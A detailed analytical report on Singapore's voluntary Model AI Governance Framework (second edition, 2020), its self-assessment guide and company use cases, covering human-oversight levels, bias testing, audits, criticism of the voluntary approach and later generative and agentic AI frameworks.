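# Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, second edition (2020), with its self-assessment guide and use cases

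## Where the second edition came from and what feedback changed

The Model AI Governance Framework is a set of voluntary recommendations from the Singapore government to organisations that deploy artificial intelligence (AI) at scale. It covers who in an organisation is responsible for an AI system, how closely people supervise the system's decisions, how staff manage data and models, and what the organisation tells customers about these matters. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the country's data protection regulator, released the first edition in January 2019 and the second, hereafter the Model Framework, on 21 January 2020, both at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos.

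The PDPC's *Second Edition of Model AI Governance Framework Now Available* (2020) introduced two companion documents on the same day as the framework. The Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations (ISAGO), written with the World Economic Forum, is a list of questions for comparing an organisation's practices with the Model Framework. The Compendium of Use Cases describes how named organisations govern their AI. The main text, the PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), also carries the name of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency in charge of developing Singapore's digital economy. Section 5 of the Personal Data Protection Act 2012 designates the IMDA as the PDPC, so the two are legally one body.

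### The Advisory Council and the first edition

The work began in June 2018 with three linked initiatives: an Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data, a PDPC discussion paper on responsible AI, and a research programme at Singapore Management University. IMDA's *Singapore Implements Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics Initiatives* set out a plan for the Minister for Communications and Information to appoint the Council, with V.K. Rajah, a former Attorney-General, as its first chairman. The minister, S Iswaran, announced the full membership on 30 August 2018.

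Eight of the eleven members came from business, going by the posts listed in IMDA's *Council Members of the Advisory Council on the Ethical use of AI*. Three worked for large technology companies: Jenni Aldrich at Google, Andreas Ebert at Microsoft and Sara Yu Siying at Alibaba. Piyush Gupta ran the bank DBS, and Chia Song Hwee was president of the investment company Temasek International. Amit Anand had co-founded Jungle Ventures, Hamidah Aidillah Mustafa had founded Parrot Social, and Chen Wei was chief operating officer of Social Credits. The other three members were Rajah, by then at a barristers' chambers, Professor Chan Heng Chee of the Singapore University of Technology and Design, and Peter Ho, who chaired the steering committee of the National Supercomputing Centre. IMDA's *Composition of the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes the members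 as including advocates of social and consumer interests, though none of the listed posts is at a consumer association.

The Council's job was to advise the IMDA and help it consult company ethics boards, consumer representatives and investors. It would also help the government write standards and codes of practice, which the IMDA said were "for the voluntary adoption by the industry". The government had therefore decided against binding rules before the drafting. According to Scoop's *Inaugural Meeting of Singapore's Council on AI and Data* (2018), the members first met on 30 November 2018 and discussed the PDPC's June paper. Less than eight weeks later, the PDPC had turned that paper into the first edition.

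IMDA's *Singapore Releases Asia's First Model AI Governance Framework* (2019) called the framework a living document. The PDPC's *A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Public Consultation* (2019) invited organisations to discuss the recommended measures, try them out and send feedback by 30 June 2019. The consultation therefore also served as a pilot, since companies could report on their experience of using the measures.

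### Principles, scope and legal standing

Both editions share two guiding principles. The first is that organisations that use AI in decision-making should make sure the process is explainable, transparent and fair. The PDPC concedes that nobody can achieve this perfectly, and asks organisations to come as close as they can. The second is that AI solutions should be human-centric, which means that people's interests, including their well-being and safety, should be the primary considerations when an organisation designs, develops and deploys AI.

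The recommendations fall into four areas. Internal governance involves adapting existing oversight structures, or setting up new ones, so that someone is responsible for the values and risks involved in algorithmic decisions. Human involvement covers which risks the organisation will accept and whether a person approves each decision, supervises the system or has no role. Operations management covers developing, selecting and maintaining AI models, including the data behind them. Stakeholder interaction and communication covers what the organisation tells customers and others, and how it manages relations with them.

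The framework is intended for organisations that use AI in their own operations or products, such as a lender that processes loan applications or a ride-hailing company. The PDPC distinguishes them from "AI solution providers", which build the systems, although a company that develops its own AI is both. The guidance covers organisations of any size in any sector and applies mainly to machine learning, in which a model learns patterns from data.

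The Model Framework is not meant for organisations that only use off-the-shelf software updated to include AI. It does not cover intellectual property, legal liability for AI, or effects on society such as those on employment and competition. It also does not address catastrophic failure after a cyber-attack on an organisation that depends heavily on AI, though organisations remain responsible for the safety and reliability of what they sell. These are large omissions, since an employer could follow every recommendation while replacing its whole workforce.

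"Voluntary" here means that the Model Framework creates no legal duties of its own. "Accountability-based" roughly means that an organisation takes responsibility for the risks of its AI, records what it decided and why, and can then answer a customer or regulator who challenges it. The PDPC expects adoption to help an organisation demonstrate accountable practices in data management and protection, and gives the Personal Data Protection Act as an example. But adoption "will not absolve organisations from compliance with current laws and regulations".

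The second edition adds a warning that finance, healthcare and legal services may have their own rules or guidelines, and that adopting the Model Framework does not show that a firm complies with them. The PDPC's example is the FEAT Principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, which the Monetary Authority of Singapore issued for financial firms in November 2018. The PDPC's summary of changes does not mention this warning.

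### Who gave feedback

In his foreword, Iswaran credits the experience of organisations that had adopted AI and feedback from Singapore's participation in the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group and the expert group on AI of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In the text, the international work is most visible in an annex that compiles ethical principles from other sources. These sources now include a European Commission communication and the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, and the annex has a new entry on accountability. The annex is for reference only, and the PDPC notes that the Model Framework does not address every principle in it.

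The acknowledgements thank 38 individuals and organisations for feedback, up from 19 in the PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* of January 2019. Eighteen names appear in both. Most are companies, including Apple, Google, Facebook, Mastercard and Standard Chartered Bank, with a few trade bodies and a handful of others. DBS, Google, Microsoft and Temasek International each also had an executive on the Advisory Council. CUJO AI, Mastercard, Suade Labs, Grab, pymetrics, Facebook and MSD gave feedback and also appear in the text as examples of good practice. Heavy company involvement makes sense for voluntary guidance, but it means that the same firms helped to shape the recommendations and to illustrate them.

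Two of the less corporate names on the list published something about their requests. LawTech.Asia, which writes about law and technology, responded on 24 June 2019 with a version of the guidance tailored to legal technology firms. Its main criticism was that the PDPC could explain some guidelines further and state the first edition's aims more specifically.

The Non-Profit Working Group on AI's *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework"* (2019) is far more detailed. Its contributors included members of DataKind SG and Effective Altruism SG, academics and data scientists, and they spent three months annotating the first edition paragraph by paragraph. They wanted clearer definitions of fairness and human-centricity, a fuller account of possible harms, and an explicit statement that companies have a responsibility to avoid harming society. They also objected that the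 first edition's acknowledgements listed only corporations and trade organisations. The second edition's acknowledgements include the group, so the PDPC evidently received the submission. It is unclear whether the PDPC acted on any particular request, because the official summary never attributes a change to a contributor.

### What changed between the editions

The PDPC renamed two of the four areas. "Determining AI Decision-Making Model" became "Determining the level of human involvement in AI-augmented decision-making". The Non-Profit Working Group on AI had proposed "Assessing Risk and Calibrating Human Oversight", arguing that search engines, chatbots and image generators do not really make decisions. Like the group's proposal, the new title mentions the human role, but it keeps the reference to decision-making that the group had objected to. "Customer Relationship Management" became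 "Stakeholder interaction and communication", a change the group had not requested, and the advice now covers other audiences inside and outside the organisation as well as customers.

Within the first of these areas, the PDPC clarified the middle level of human involvement, human-over-the-loop. The first edition described only a person who adjusts parameters while the algorithm runs. The second describes a supervisor who can take control when the model fails or meets something unexpected. (The example is still a driver who changes route on a GPS navigator, which fits the old definition rather better than the new one.)

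The PDPC also added factors for choosing the level of human involvement, beyond how likely and how severe a harm is. Organisations may now consider whether the harm is physical or intangible, whether it is reversible, and whether human involvement is feasible, which it is not in high-speed trading. The first edition had already listed reversibility and technical feasibility among the considerations for letting customers opt out of AI, so reversibility was less new than the summary of changes suggests.

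The second edition added robustness, reproducibility and auditability to its advice on algorithms. Robustness is a system's ability to cope with errors and bad input. Reproducibility means that an independent team can get the same results from the organisation's documentation, and auditability means that outsiders can examine how the system behaves. Of the three, the PDPC presents only robustness as essential. It describes the other two as more resource-intensive and perhaps relevant only to specific features or scenarios. This fits the edition's new risk-based approach, under which organisations concentrate on the functions that affect people most.

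According to the official summary, the second edition clarified that audits take place only when necessary and only at a regulator's request. The first edition already tied them to such a request, whether the organisation or its technology supplier did the work. The PDPC added the phrase "as part of a forensic investigation", a sentence reserving audits for cases where they would clearly benefit an investigation, and more about protecting trade secrets. The Non-Profit Working Group on AI had instead wanted the PDPC to name specific triggers for an audit, such as a system that begins to favour one demographic group grossly over another, but the second edition names none.

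The closest match between a submission and a change concerns the use-case annex. The first edition ended with a single case, a system from the company UCARE.AI that estimates hospital bills in advance for four private hospitals. According to the case study, automation reduces the likelihood of human bias, and discrimination by income or insurance coverage "would be effectively negated". The Non-Profit Working Group on AI pointed out that the first claim could be made about almost any automated predictor, and that the study offered no justification for the second. It found no mention of who was responsible for AI at the company, and asked for a more detailed case addressing each part of the framework. The PDPC then removed the annex, put company illustrations into the main text, and published the Compendium, whose cases it describes as aligned with all sections of the Model Framework. However,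 the pilot had invited companies to report their experience, so the PDPC might have collected more cases without the submission.

The first edition advised that a customer could reasonably ask for human review of a fully automated decision, but that if a person had checked the AI's output before confirming it, the case was no different from a decision made without AI. The Non-Profit Working Group on AI warned against ruling out review in such cases, since a person who picks from options generated by an AI may not choose as they would have alone. The second edition omits the passage, which is another change that matches the feedback but is missing from the official summary.

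The PDPC did not act on other requests from the group. The group had asked for guidance on off-the-shelf AI, because many organisations buy their systems from vendors, and for advice on cyber-attacks. The second edition excludes both topics in almost the same words as the first. The group had also wanted the guidance to cover AI that does not learn from data, such as expert systems built on hand-written rules, but the PDPC instead made the focus on machine learning more explicit.

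The second edition also removes a warning from its example about an online food shop. In the first edition, the example ended with the possibility that the shop's recommendations might keep steering certain customers towards sugary drinks, in which case the shop should adjust the model.

The most pervasive change, which the official summary omits, is that the recommendations became softer. In 2020 the PDPC often wrote that organisations might consider doing what it had said in 2019 they "should" do.

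| Recommendation | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Build listed features into internal governance | "should include some or all" | "may wish to consider including" |
| Set up a sound system of risk management | "should" | "can consider" |
| Give each deployed model an owner within a department | "should" | "ideal" |
| Let a person take control of a safety-critical system | "should ensure" | "would be prudent" |
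| Open feedback and review channels for customers | "should put in place" | "are encouraged to put in place" |

The two guiding principles kept their "should", and the second edition removed no legal duty because the first was never binding. But the wording matters when judging whether a company has followed the guidance. A company that set up no risk management system fell short of the first edition, but it can meet the second edition's wording by considering such a system and deciding against it.

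## How the framework works, from assigning responsibility to informing customers

Suppose a lender wants a machine learning model to process its loan applications, one of the uses the PDPC mentions. The lender would decide who is responsible for the model, how much control people have over its decisions, how staff manage the data and the model, and what applicants are told about it. The PDPC expects organisations to adopt only the measures relevant to them, so much of the work is deciding which ones are. The guidance helps with this more in some areas than in others.

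### Assigning responsibility

The lender would make particular staff or departments responsible for assessing risks, training and monitoring the model, and answering applicants' questions. The PDPC suggests using existing structures where possible, so a bank could add AI to the risk management it already does. Staff who work directly with the model may need training to interpret its output and detect bias. A customer service officer needs to know enough to recognise when to call an expert.

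Mastercard, for example, gives each proposed AI project an initial risk score, based on factors such as the types and sources of data and the effect on individuals, and looks for ways to reduce the risk. Low-risk projects go straight to model development, while high-risk ones go to a Governance Council, whose members include the heads of data, privacy and information security. The data and privacy officers check that the data is fit for purpose, that the purpose is ethical and that the company has sufficiently reduced potential harms.

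This makes careful review practical, because senior staff only look at the risky projects. But it depends heavily on the initial score, since a project wrongly scored as low-risk never reaches the Council. The PDPC doesn't give Mastercard's scoring formula or threshold, so another company could copy the committee but not the test that decides which projects go to it.

### Choosing the level of human involvement

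The lender would next write down what it wants from AI, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions, and weigh this against the risks. Some risks appear only at group level. The PDPC's example is a stock recommendation algorithm that leads many investors to make similar trades at once, which makes the market more volatile. The PDPC advises organisations to document their reasoning in a risk impact assessment and review it periodically.

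There are three levels of human involvement:

- Human-in-the-loop means that the AI only recommends, and nothing happens until a person acts. For example, a doctor may use AI to identify possible diagnoses but makes the final decision. The system has to give the doctor enough information to judge its recommendation, such as the factors it used and their weights.
- Human-over-the-loop means that the AI acts while a person supervises and can take over or adjust it, for instance when the model fails.
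- Human-out-of-the-loop means that the AI decides and acts with no option of human override. Examples include product recommendations and software that optimises an airline's schedule.

The PDPC's example of human-over-the-loop, a satnav, fits the definition of human-in-the-loop, because the car does not follow the suggested route unless the driver steers it. The PDPC's advice on record-keeping contains a better example, a self-driving car that asks the driver to take over. The distinction matters to the lender because a supervisor who watches a system approve loans has much less control than an officer who signs off each one.

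To help organisations choose a level, the PDPC provides the probability-severity matrix, a two-by-two grid of how likely and how serious a harm is. In its example, an online shop wants to automate food recommendations using customers' browsing and purchase histories. The shop can define harm as the impact of recommendations that do not meet customers' perceived needs. Severity may then be low, because customers decide for themselves whether to buy. Probability may be high or low, depending on how well the system works. The PDPC concludes that the shop can use a human-out-of-the-loop approach, which the shop reviews regularly.

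This is the only case in which the PDPC links a position in the matrix to a level, and the level does not depend on probability. The PDPC assigns no level to the two high-severity cells, although organisations need guidance most when a mistake could be serious. Human-in-the-loop seems the natural choice when a harm is both severe and likely. But if the harm is severe and unlikely, an organisation could reasonably argue for either human approval of each decision or human supervision. The PDPC comes closest to a rule in its separate advice on safety-critical systems, which is to let a person take control or, if that is impossible, to make sure the system can shut down safely.

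The organisation also decides what counts as harm. The PDPC notes that a wrong diagnosis in a hospital and a wrong recommendation in a clothing shop raise different considerations, so some flexibility is reasonable in guidance for every sector. However, the choice of definition can determine how severe the harm appears. If the food shop had counted effects on customers' health, the concern behind the first edition's warning about sugary drinks, it might not have rated the severity as low. Our lender could define the harm of a wrong refusal as the inconvenience of applying elsewhere, or as a family losing the chance to buy a home. The PDPC calls the shop a simple illustration and suggests testing the method on harder cases, but does not work through one.

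Grab and Suade Labs reached opposite conclusions about how much human oversight their systems needed. Neither illustration places the system in a cell of the matrix. Grab, the ride-hailing company, uses AI to match drivers with trips and makes over 5,000 allocations a minute. It decided that people could not review so many, and that a less than optimal allocation often causes little or no harm to life. It therefore chose a human-out-of-the-loop approach, while continuously reviewing the model's performance.

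The volume of trips rules out human-in-the-loop but not human-over-the-loop, since a supervisor could watch the overall results and step in when something goes wrong. Grab's continuous review sounds rather like supervision, so the boundary between human-over-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop is blurry in practice. Grab's account of harm is also narrow. It covers harm to life, as well as efficiency and cost for customers, but leaves out drivers' earnings, which trip allocations presumably affect too.

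Suade Labs sells software that helps financial institutions produce regulatory reports and analyse the effects of regulation. Interpreting the results takes legal or policy expertise, and a wrong suggestion could lead a client into a costly breach of the rules. Suade therefore chose human-in-the-loop, but it uses human-over-the-loop for tuning the model. The model automatically favours false positives over false negatives, and a person can adjust it for users who prefer the reverse. Suade's case suggests that the level of human involvement should be set for each decision rather than for a whole product. Similarly, the lender could automate approvals and require a person to confirm refusals.

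### Looking after the data

The lender would then need to know its data's lineage, which covers where the data came from, how staff collected and changed it, and how they keep it accurate. Staff can trace lineage backward from the data's final use to its source, forward from the source, or both. If the model refused applicants because their incomes were recorded incorrectly, backward tracing could help staff find where the error entered. Tracing is harder when a third party has combined data from several sources, and the PDPC advises organisations to assess the risks of using such data.

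Selection bias occurs when the data does not fully represent the people or conditions the model will be used on. The PDPC gives the example of a facial recognition system trained only on Asian faces and then used on a population that includes non-Asian people. A lender's records may have a less obvious gap, since they show whether past borrowers repaid but not whether rejected applicants would have. The PDPC recommends using data from a variety of reliable sources and testing whether the model systematically disadvantages any demographic group. It also warns against removing attributes from the data too early, because this can make bias harder to find.

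The recruitment company pymetrics builds a profile for a job from games played by a client's top-performing employees, then compares applicants with the profile. Before deployment, each model must pass a fairness test, the four-fifths rule from US employment law, which requires a legally protected group's pass rate to be at least 80% of the majority group's. If 50 of 100 men pass, for example, at least 40 of 100 women must pass. After deployment, the company tests the model again on real applicants and adjusts the model if it finds bias.

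The rule only compares pass rates, so a model can satisfy it while being bad at identifying who would do the job well. The profile also depends on whom the client regards as a top performer, and any bias in that judgement could carry over into the profile. Still, the rule is a clear standard that a model can fail, and it is the only numerical test of fairness in the Model Framework. The PDPC does not recommend a threshold, so the lender would have to find or invent one.

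### Checking the model, and why audits come last

The PDPC treats explainability, robustness and regular tuning as basic measures for a model, with repeatability as the alternative where a model is hard to explain. Even these may not be feasible or cost-effective for every algorithm, so the risk-based approach applies to them too.

A model is explainable if the lender can explain how it works and how it arrives at a particular prediction. The lender can record why staff chose certain features and models, and can use tools such as a surrogate model, a simpler model that approximates the complicated one. If explaining the model is not practical, the lender can instead document that it is repeatable, meaning that it gives consistent results in the same scenario. Repeatability is a much weaker assurance, because a model that always discriminates against women is repeatable. The PDPC acknowledges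 that repeatability is not equivalent to explainability. One practice it suggests under repeatability does address discrimination, by checking that a decision stays the same when a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, changes.

For robustness, the lender would test how the model handles foreseeable input errors. For regular tuning, it would update the model as customers' behaviour changes. The tests should resemble the conditions of real use. Otherwise, the PDPC warns, a warehouse robot might learn that every human it must avoid wears a white lab coat.

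The PDPC reserves traceability, reproducibility and auditability for particular cases. Traceability means clearly documenting the model's decisions and the data and processes behind them. Whether this is worth the effort depends on the likelihood and severity of harm, how far the organisation has already tried out the model, and what the industry's regulators need. For reproducibility, the lender could prepare files that let an independent team repeat each step of the model's development. For auditability, it could keep comprehensive records of where its data came from and how staff processed it.

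Symphony AyasdiAI, whose clients are mainly US banks and financial firms, sells software that automatically documents how a model is built. Its clients use the records to show the US Federal Reserve how they selected their final models. The banks have a strong reason to keep these records because a regulator demands the evidence, but a company following voluntary guidance may not have such a reason.

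An algorithm audit establishes how the algorithms in a model actually operate. Under Annex B of the Model Framework, an audit is a last resort because it is slow and expensive, it may require outside experts, most people may not understand the report, and the algorithm may be a trade secret. The PDPC advises first checking whether existing information, such as product descriptions, training records and the history of the data, is sufficient and credible. An audit becomes useful when there is reason to doubt that information.

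This order is sensible for saving money, but the organisation produces most of the information that comes first. An outsider who sees only the lender's account may struggle to find a reason to doubt it. The lender also may not have kept the records an auditor would need, because the PDPC recommends auditability only for some features.

### What customers learn

The PDPC encourages organisations to tell people whether a product or service uses AI and, where appropriate, how the AI affects decisions about them. A lender might tell an applicant that a poor credit rating could lead other lenders to refuse them too, and that it can reverse its decision if they provide more evidence of creditworthiness. A principle of equivalence offers some guidance on how much to disclose, since the same standards should apply whether or not AI was involved in the decision.

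Technical detail may not help a refused applicant much, so the PDPC suggests a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower". The applicant can act on this without understanding the model. But it does not show how the model weighs debt against income, or whether some other change would have been easier. Organisations may also withhold details that would expose confidential business information or help criminals avoid fraud detection.

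Two of the company illustrations cover communication. Facebook's "Why am I seeing this post?" feature explains how a user's past interactions affected the ranking of posts, and it links to controls for changing the ranking. The pharmaceutical company MSD has an internal chatbot for IT questions, which forwards a request to a person if it hasn't given a satisfactory answer after three attempts. Both designs are useful, but they deal with matters far less serious than a refused loan.

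The PDPC lists six factors for deciding whether to let people opt out of AI. Two concern the individual: the degree of harm and whether the decision can be reversed. The other four are whether there is another way to decide, its cost or trade-offs, the complexity of running parallel systems, and technical feasibility. The PDPC does not rank the factors, so the lender could refuse an opt-out mainly because a second process would be expensive. The PDPC says it would then be "prudent" to consider other recourse, such as a channel for reviewing decisions.

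The PDPC considers it reasonable to offer human review of a fully autonomous decision that may have a material effect on a consumer. Refusing a loan would presumably qualify, though the organisation interprets "material", as it does "harm".

### Criticism of the voluntary approach

The Model Framework is voluntary, so the lender could decline to do any of this. In *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), Manoj Harjani described Singapore's approach as existing law supplemented by voluntary guidelines, and thought it unclear whether this was sufficient given the risks of some AI applications. *A Difficult Act to Maintain*, a response published in the same journal, argued that soft regulation is a strategic decision to let market actors build most of the infrastructure, rather than a neutral choice.

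Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister, defended a "very light touch in terms of regulation" at Davos in 2025, saying it leaves flexibility as the technology evolves. The Civil Service College's *Governing AI* calls such approaches "optimal" for facilitating innovation and safeguarding consumers, and promises regular review. *Governing intelligence* (Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde, 2025) classifies the approach as quasi-regulation, in which a government influences businesses without formal rules. It adds that Singapore can legislate quickly when it considers this necessary, which makes starting with voluntary measures less risky there than in countries with slower legislatures.

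In April 2023 He Ting Ru, a Member of Parliament, asked for a timeline for AI regulation. According to the Leader of the Opposition's *Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence Governance in Singapore* (2023), the government cited the Model Framework and companies that had adopted it, but gave no timeline. In February 2026 another Member, Cai Yinzhou, asked how the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) would audit AI models for compliance with the framework. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards were still developing and described its guidelines and tools, but mentioned no plan for audits.

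Alex Yeo asked whether the ministry would mandate human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people. MDDI (2026) replied in July that the need for regulation depends on how organisations deploy AI, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. It added that employers who use AI must still comply with the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act, and that Parliament had already passed a law against manipulated content depicting election candidates. It did not set a threshold or commit to mandatory oversight.

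The government is right that a company is still bound by the law when it uses AI. But a refused loan applicant needs to know roughly what happened to make good use of a legal remedy. The Model Framework encourages lenders to disclose their use of AI and explain their decisions, but careless lenders are the most likely to ignore this.

### Human oversight of generative and agentic AI

Singapore has since published separate frameworks for newer kinds of AI. On 30 May 2024, the government launched guidance on models that produce text, images and other media, as reported in The Nation's *S'pore launches new governance framework for generative AI*. AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), developed with IMDA, has neither the three levels of human involvement nor the matrix. Human checking of a model's output comes up mainly in a footnote about alerting people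 when the model's confidence shows that they need to verify something. The framework focuses mainly on how to share responsibility between model developers, cloud providers and the companies that deploy applications, according to how much each controls. The foundation also encourages independent testing as a way to earn trust, a clear change from Annex B, though such tests need not expose how an algorithm works.

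Human oversight became central again with agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and take actions over several steps, such as updating a database or making a payment. The minister, Josephine Teo, announced a framework for these systems at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA published a revised version on 20 May. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes four levels of human oversight. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, and the person can intervene at any time. At the third, it needs approval only for critical steps or failures. At the fourth, it needs no approval, though people may audit its actions afterwards.

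Oversight therefore applies to individual actions within a task. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and lets users add their own limits, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount. It also addresses people's tendency to trust a system that has usually been right, which the PDPC did not cover in its advice on human-in-the-loop. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, since few overrides or very fast approvals may mean that reviewers are not really checking. A low override rate could also mean that the agent makes few mistakes, so organisations should treat it as a reason to investigate.

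The company Dayos provides a worked example of the kind the 2020 matrix lacked. It scored each type of internal IT request on how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether human review was realistic.

| Share of requests | Example | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | The agent, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Diagnosing failed connections between systems | The agent proposes a fix, and an engineer must approve it |
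| 10% | Security changes | People only |

The three questions cover severity, reversibility and feasibility, but not probability. Severity comes from the PDPC's matrix, and the other two were among the additional factors in a footnote to it. The answers give each type of request a definite level, including a category in which the AI may not act at all.

*Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on legal definitions of agentic AI, objects to the 2020 definition of human-out-of-the-loop, under which the AI has "full control". The paper argues that an AI system acts autonomously only because developers have removed the step where a person confirms an action, so regulators should examine which tools and permissions developers allow. The PDPC's definition also mentions that a human cannot override the AI, so the two descriptions are closer than the paper suggests. But the point about permissions is a good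 one, and IMDA's agentic framework covers it. The framework advises giving agents only the access they need, and blocking forbidden tools outright instead of instructing agents not to use them.

The second edition still applies, mainly to what the AI Verify Foundation calls traditional AI, meaning models that make predictions from historical data. The foundation wrote in 2024 that the edition's principles "continue to be relevant", and IMDA presents the agentic framework as building on the edition. In October 2025, MDDI (2025) still cited the Model AI Governance Framework as the government's guidance. When Cai asked in August 2026 whether the government was extending that framework to agentic systems, MDDI (2026) pointed to the separate agentic framework.

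A lender with a conventional credit-scoring model would therefore still use the 2020 guidance, which does not set a level of human involvement for severe harms. The advice would be stricter if the lender used an agent to carry out its lending decisions. In May 2026, MDDI (2026) wrote that organisations should not let agents take high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, though this guidance is also voluntary.

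## How the self-assessment guide works

ISAGO is meant to help organisations that have adopted some of the Model Framework's measures find out what they have missed. Its full text is the *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), which the World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution wrote with the IMDA and the PDPC. Tan Kiat How, who headed both Singapore bodies, thanks over 60 organisations in his foreword. The acknowledgements name 44 and again include no consumer groups, only 40 companies, two university departments, a computing society and a network of data protection officers.

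The guide (ISAGO) is for the same organisations as the Model Framework, such as an insurer that uses AI to decide on applications. Tan adds that professionals who know AI governance well could use it to assess another organisation's practices, though the guide doesn't require this.

### 64 questions in five parts

ISAGO begins with the organisation's reasons for using AI and then follows the four areas of the Model Framework.

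| Part | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | 3 | Does this use of AI fit the organisation's values? |
| Internal governance | 9 | Did senior management take part in AI governance? |
| Human involvement | 4 | Did the organisation keep reviewing risks after deployment? |
| Operations management | 32 | Did it train and test the model on different data? |
| Communication | 16 | Did it tell people that it uses AI? |

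Each question, or small group of questions, has a list of practices beside it, most of which begin with "consider". Thirteen questions carry the label "Relevant only in limited scenarios". The label makes sense for a question about safety-critical systems, but much less sense for question 4.16, on whether the training data fully represents the conditions the model will face, which matters for almost any machine learning model.

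Half of the questions concern operations, with 21 about data and 11 about the model. Most of the work therefore falls to data specialists, and a company that bought its model would need the vendor's help with many of the answers. The guide suggests asking the vendor to explain how the model works, but offers no advice if the vendor refuses. Only four questions cover human involvement, although the Model Framework leaves organisations with difficult choices about it.

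### How an insurer would answer

Suppose an insurer wants a model to approve or refuse applications for life insurance. Question 1.2 is whether the insurer has considered assessing if the benefits of using AI responsibly outweigh the costs. It could truthfully answer yes if its managers discussed a cost-benefit analysis and decided against it. A better record would be the analysis itself, including the cost of safeguards such as staff to review refusals.

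Question 3.1 is whether the insurer assessed the impact on the people and organisations affected, for example by using the probability and severity of harm, as in the matrix. The insurer would list those affected, from applicants to its sales agents, and write down what could happen to each if the model were wrong. The guide also suggests testing with groups of customers, who may point out harms that the insurer's staff overlooked.

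Question 3.2 is whether the insurer then chose an appropriate level of human involvement. The guide's advice is more concrete than the Model Framework's. A person should make the decision when human judgement would significantly improve it, while the AI can act alone when there are too many decisions to review. For human-over-the-loop, an organisation can set a confidence threshold. The insurer might let the model decide when its confidence is at least 95% and send other applications to an underwriter, though the underwriter would then miss any mistakes the model made at or above that threshold. The insurer would also record the threshold and the reasons for it.

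ISAGO's examples of decisions that need a person are bids for commodities worth millions of dollars and long-term forecasts of market share. In both, a mistake mainly costs the company money. The guide also lists operating cost and a smoother customer experience as reasons to involve people less. An insurer that relied on this advice could easily give too little weight to the applicants it wrongly refuses.

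Question 4.13 concerns unintended bias in the data. The insurer would list sensitive fields, such as gender, and measure which other fields predict them. If postcode predicts ethnicity, for example, deleting ethnicity from the data won't remove its influence. The insurer would also decide whether to look for disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a characteristic such as gender, or disparate impact, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule has worse effects on one group. A useful record would include the list of fields, the test results and any changes the insurer made.

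For question 4.20, on whether it regularly reviews and updates its data, the insurer would need a schedule, a person responsible and a log of each review. For question 5.16, on whether customers can ask for a review of important AI decisions, it could point to a published appeals procedure and a log of outcomes. But question 5.16 covers only whether customers have a way to request a review, so the insurer could answer yes even if its reviewers upheld every refusal without reading the file.

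### Two ways to detect changed data

A model can become less accurate if applicants, or the risks they face, change after its training. ISAGO describes two ways to detect this, next to questions 4.20 and 4.21.

One method is to train a second model, called a challenger, on newer data and run it alongside the main one. The challenger makes a prediction about every application but decides none of them. If it consistently does better, the guide concludes that the patterns have changed and the old data is no longer valid. The insurer should then review the data and consider replacing the main model with the challenger. The guide's conclusion about the old data is a little hasty, since the challenger may simply have had more data to learn from. The method is also slow for life insurance, because the insurer can't compare the models' accuracy until claims arrive, perhaps years later. The insurer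 also never learns whether the people it refused would have made claims.

In the other method, the insurer mixes equal numbers of rows from the training period and the current period, removes the dates, and trains a classifier to identify which period each row came from. Guessing would be right half the time. If the classifier is right 70% of the time on rows it has not seen before, the data has changed, and the fields it relies on indicate how. If it relies on age, for example, current applicants may be older.

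This method needs no claims data, so it gives an answer immediately. But the guide goes too far when it says that if the classifier fails, "you know that the data has not changed". If a new drug halves deaths from some disease, applicants may look exactly as they did before, even though the risk of insuring them has fallen. A challenger model trained on recent claims could eventually detect this, so the insurer has good reason to use both methods.

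### Separate models for men and women

The same list includes a more doubtful suggestion for models whose results lack a desired gender mix. If the bias is explainable and matches bias in the data, an organisation can consider running a separate model for each gender and combining the results to get the mix it wants. For example, an employer with ten vacancies might rank men with one model and women with the other, then hire the top five from each list. The sixth woman might be a better candidate than the fifth man, but the employer couldn't easily tell, because their scores come from different models.

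This reduces disparate impact by introducing disparate treatment, since two people with otherwise identical records could get different results because of their gender. Britain's Equality Act generally prohibits employers and service providers from treating someone less favourably because of their sex, with some exceptions, so the method could well be unlawful there. Elsewhere, its legality depends on local law and the type of decision. Insurance is especially complicated because only some countries let insurers consider gender.

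ISAGO has no legal warning beside its suggestion to consider separate models. It advises organisations generally to make sure that AI complies with existing law, but its examples are rules on driverless vehicles and competition. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, a later checklist, refers organisations that identify sensitive characteristics to the Equality Act and Singapore's guidelines on fair employment. An organisation should consult such laws and guidelines before it considers separate models.

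### No score and no outside check

ISAGO has no score or pass mark, requires no evidence, and does not involve anyone outside the organisation. It encourages organisations to document how they developed their governance, but they could answer all 64 questions from memory. It also tells organisations not to attempt every practice, because some won't apply, and lets them decide which ones do.

A completed self-assessment is very weak evidence for an outsider, because two insurers could both answer yes to question 3.1, one after a six-month study and the other after an afternoon's discussion, and their answers would look the same.

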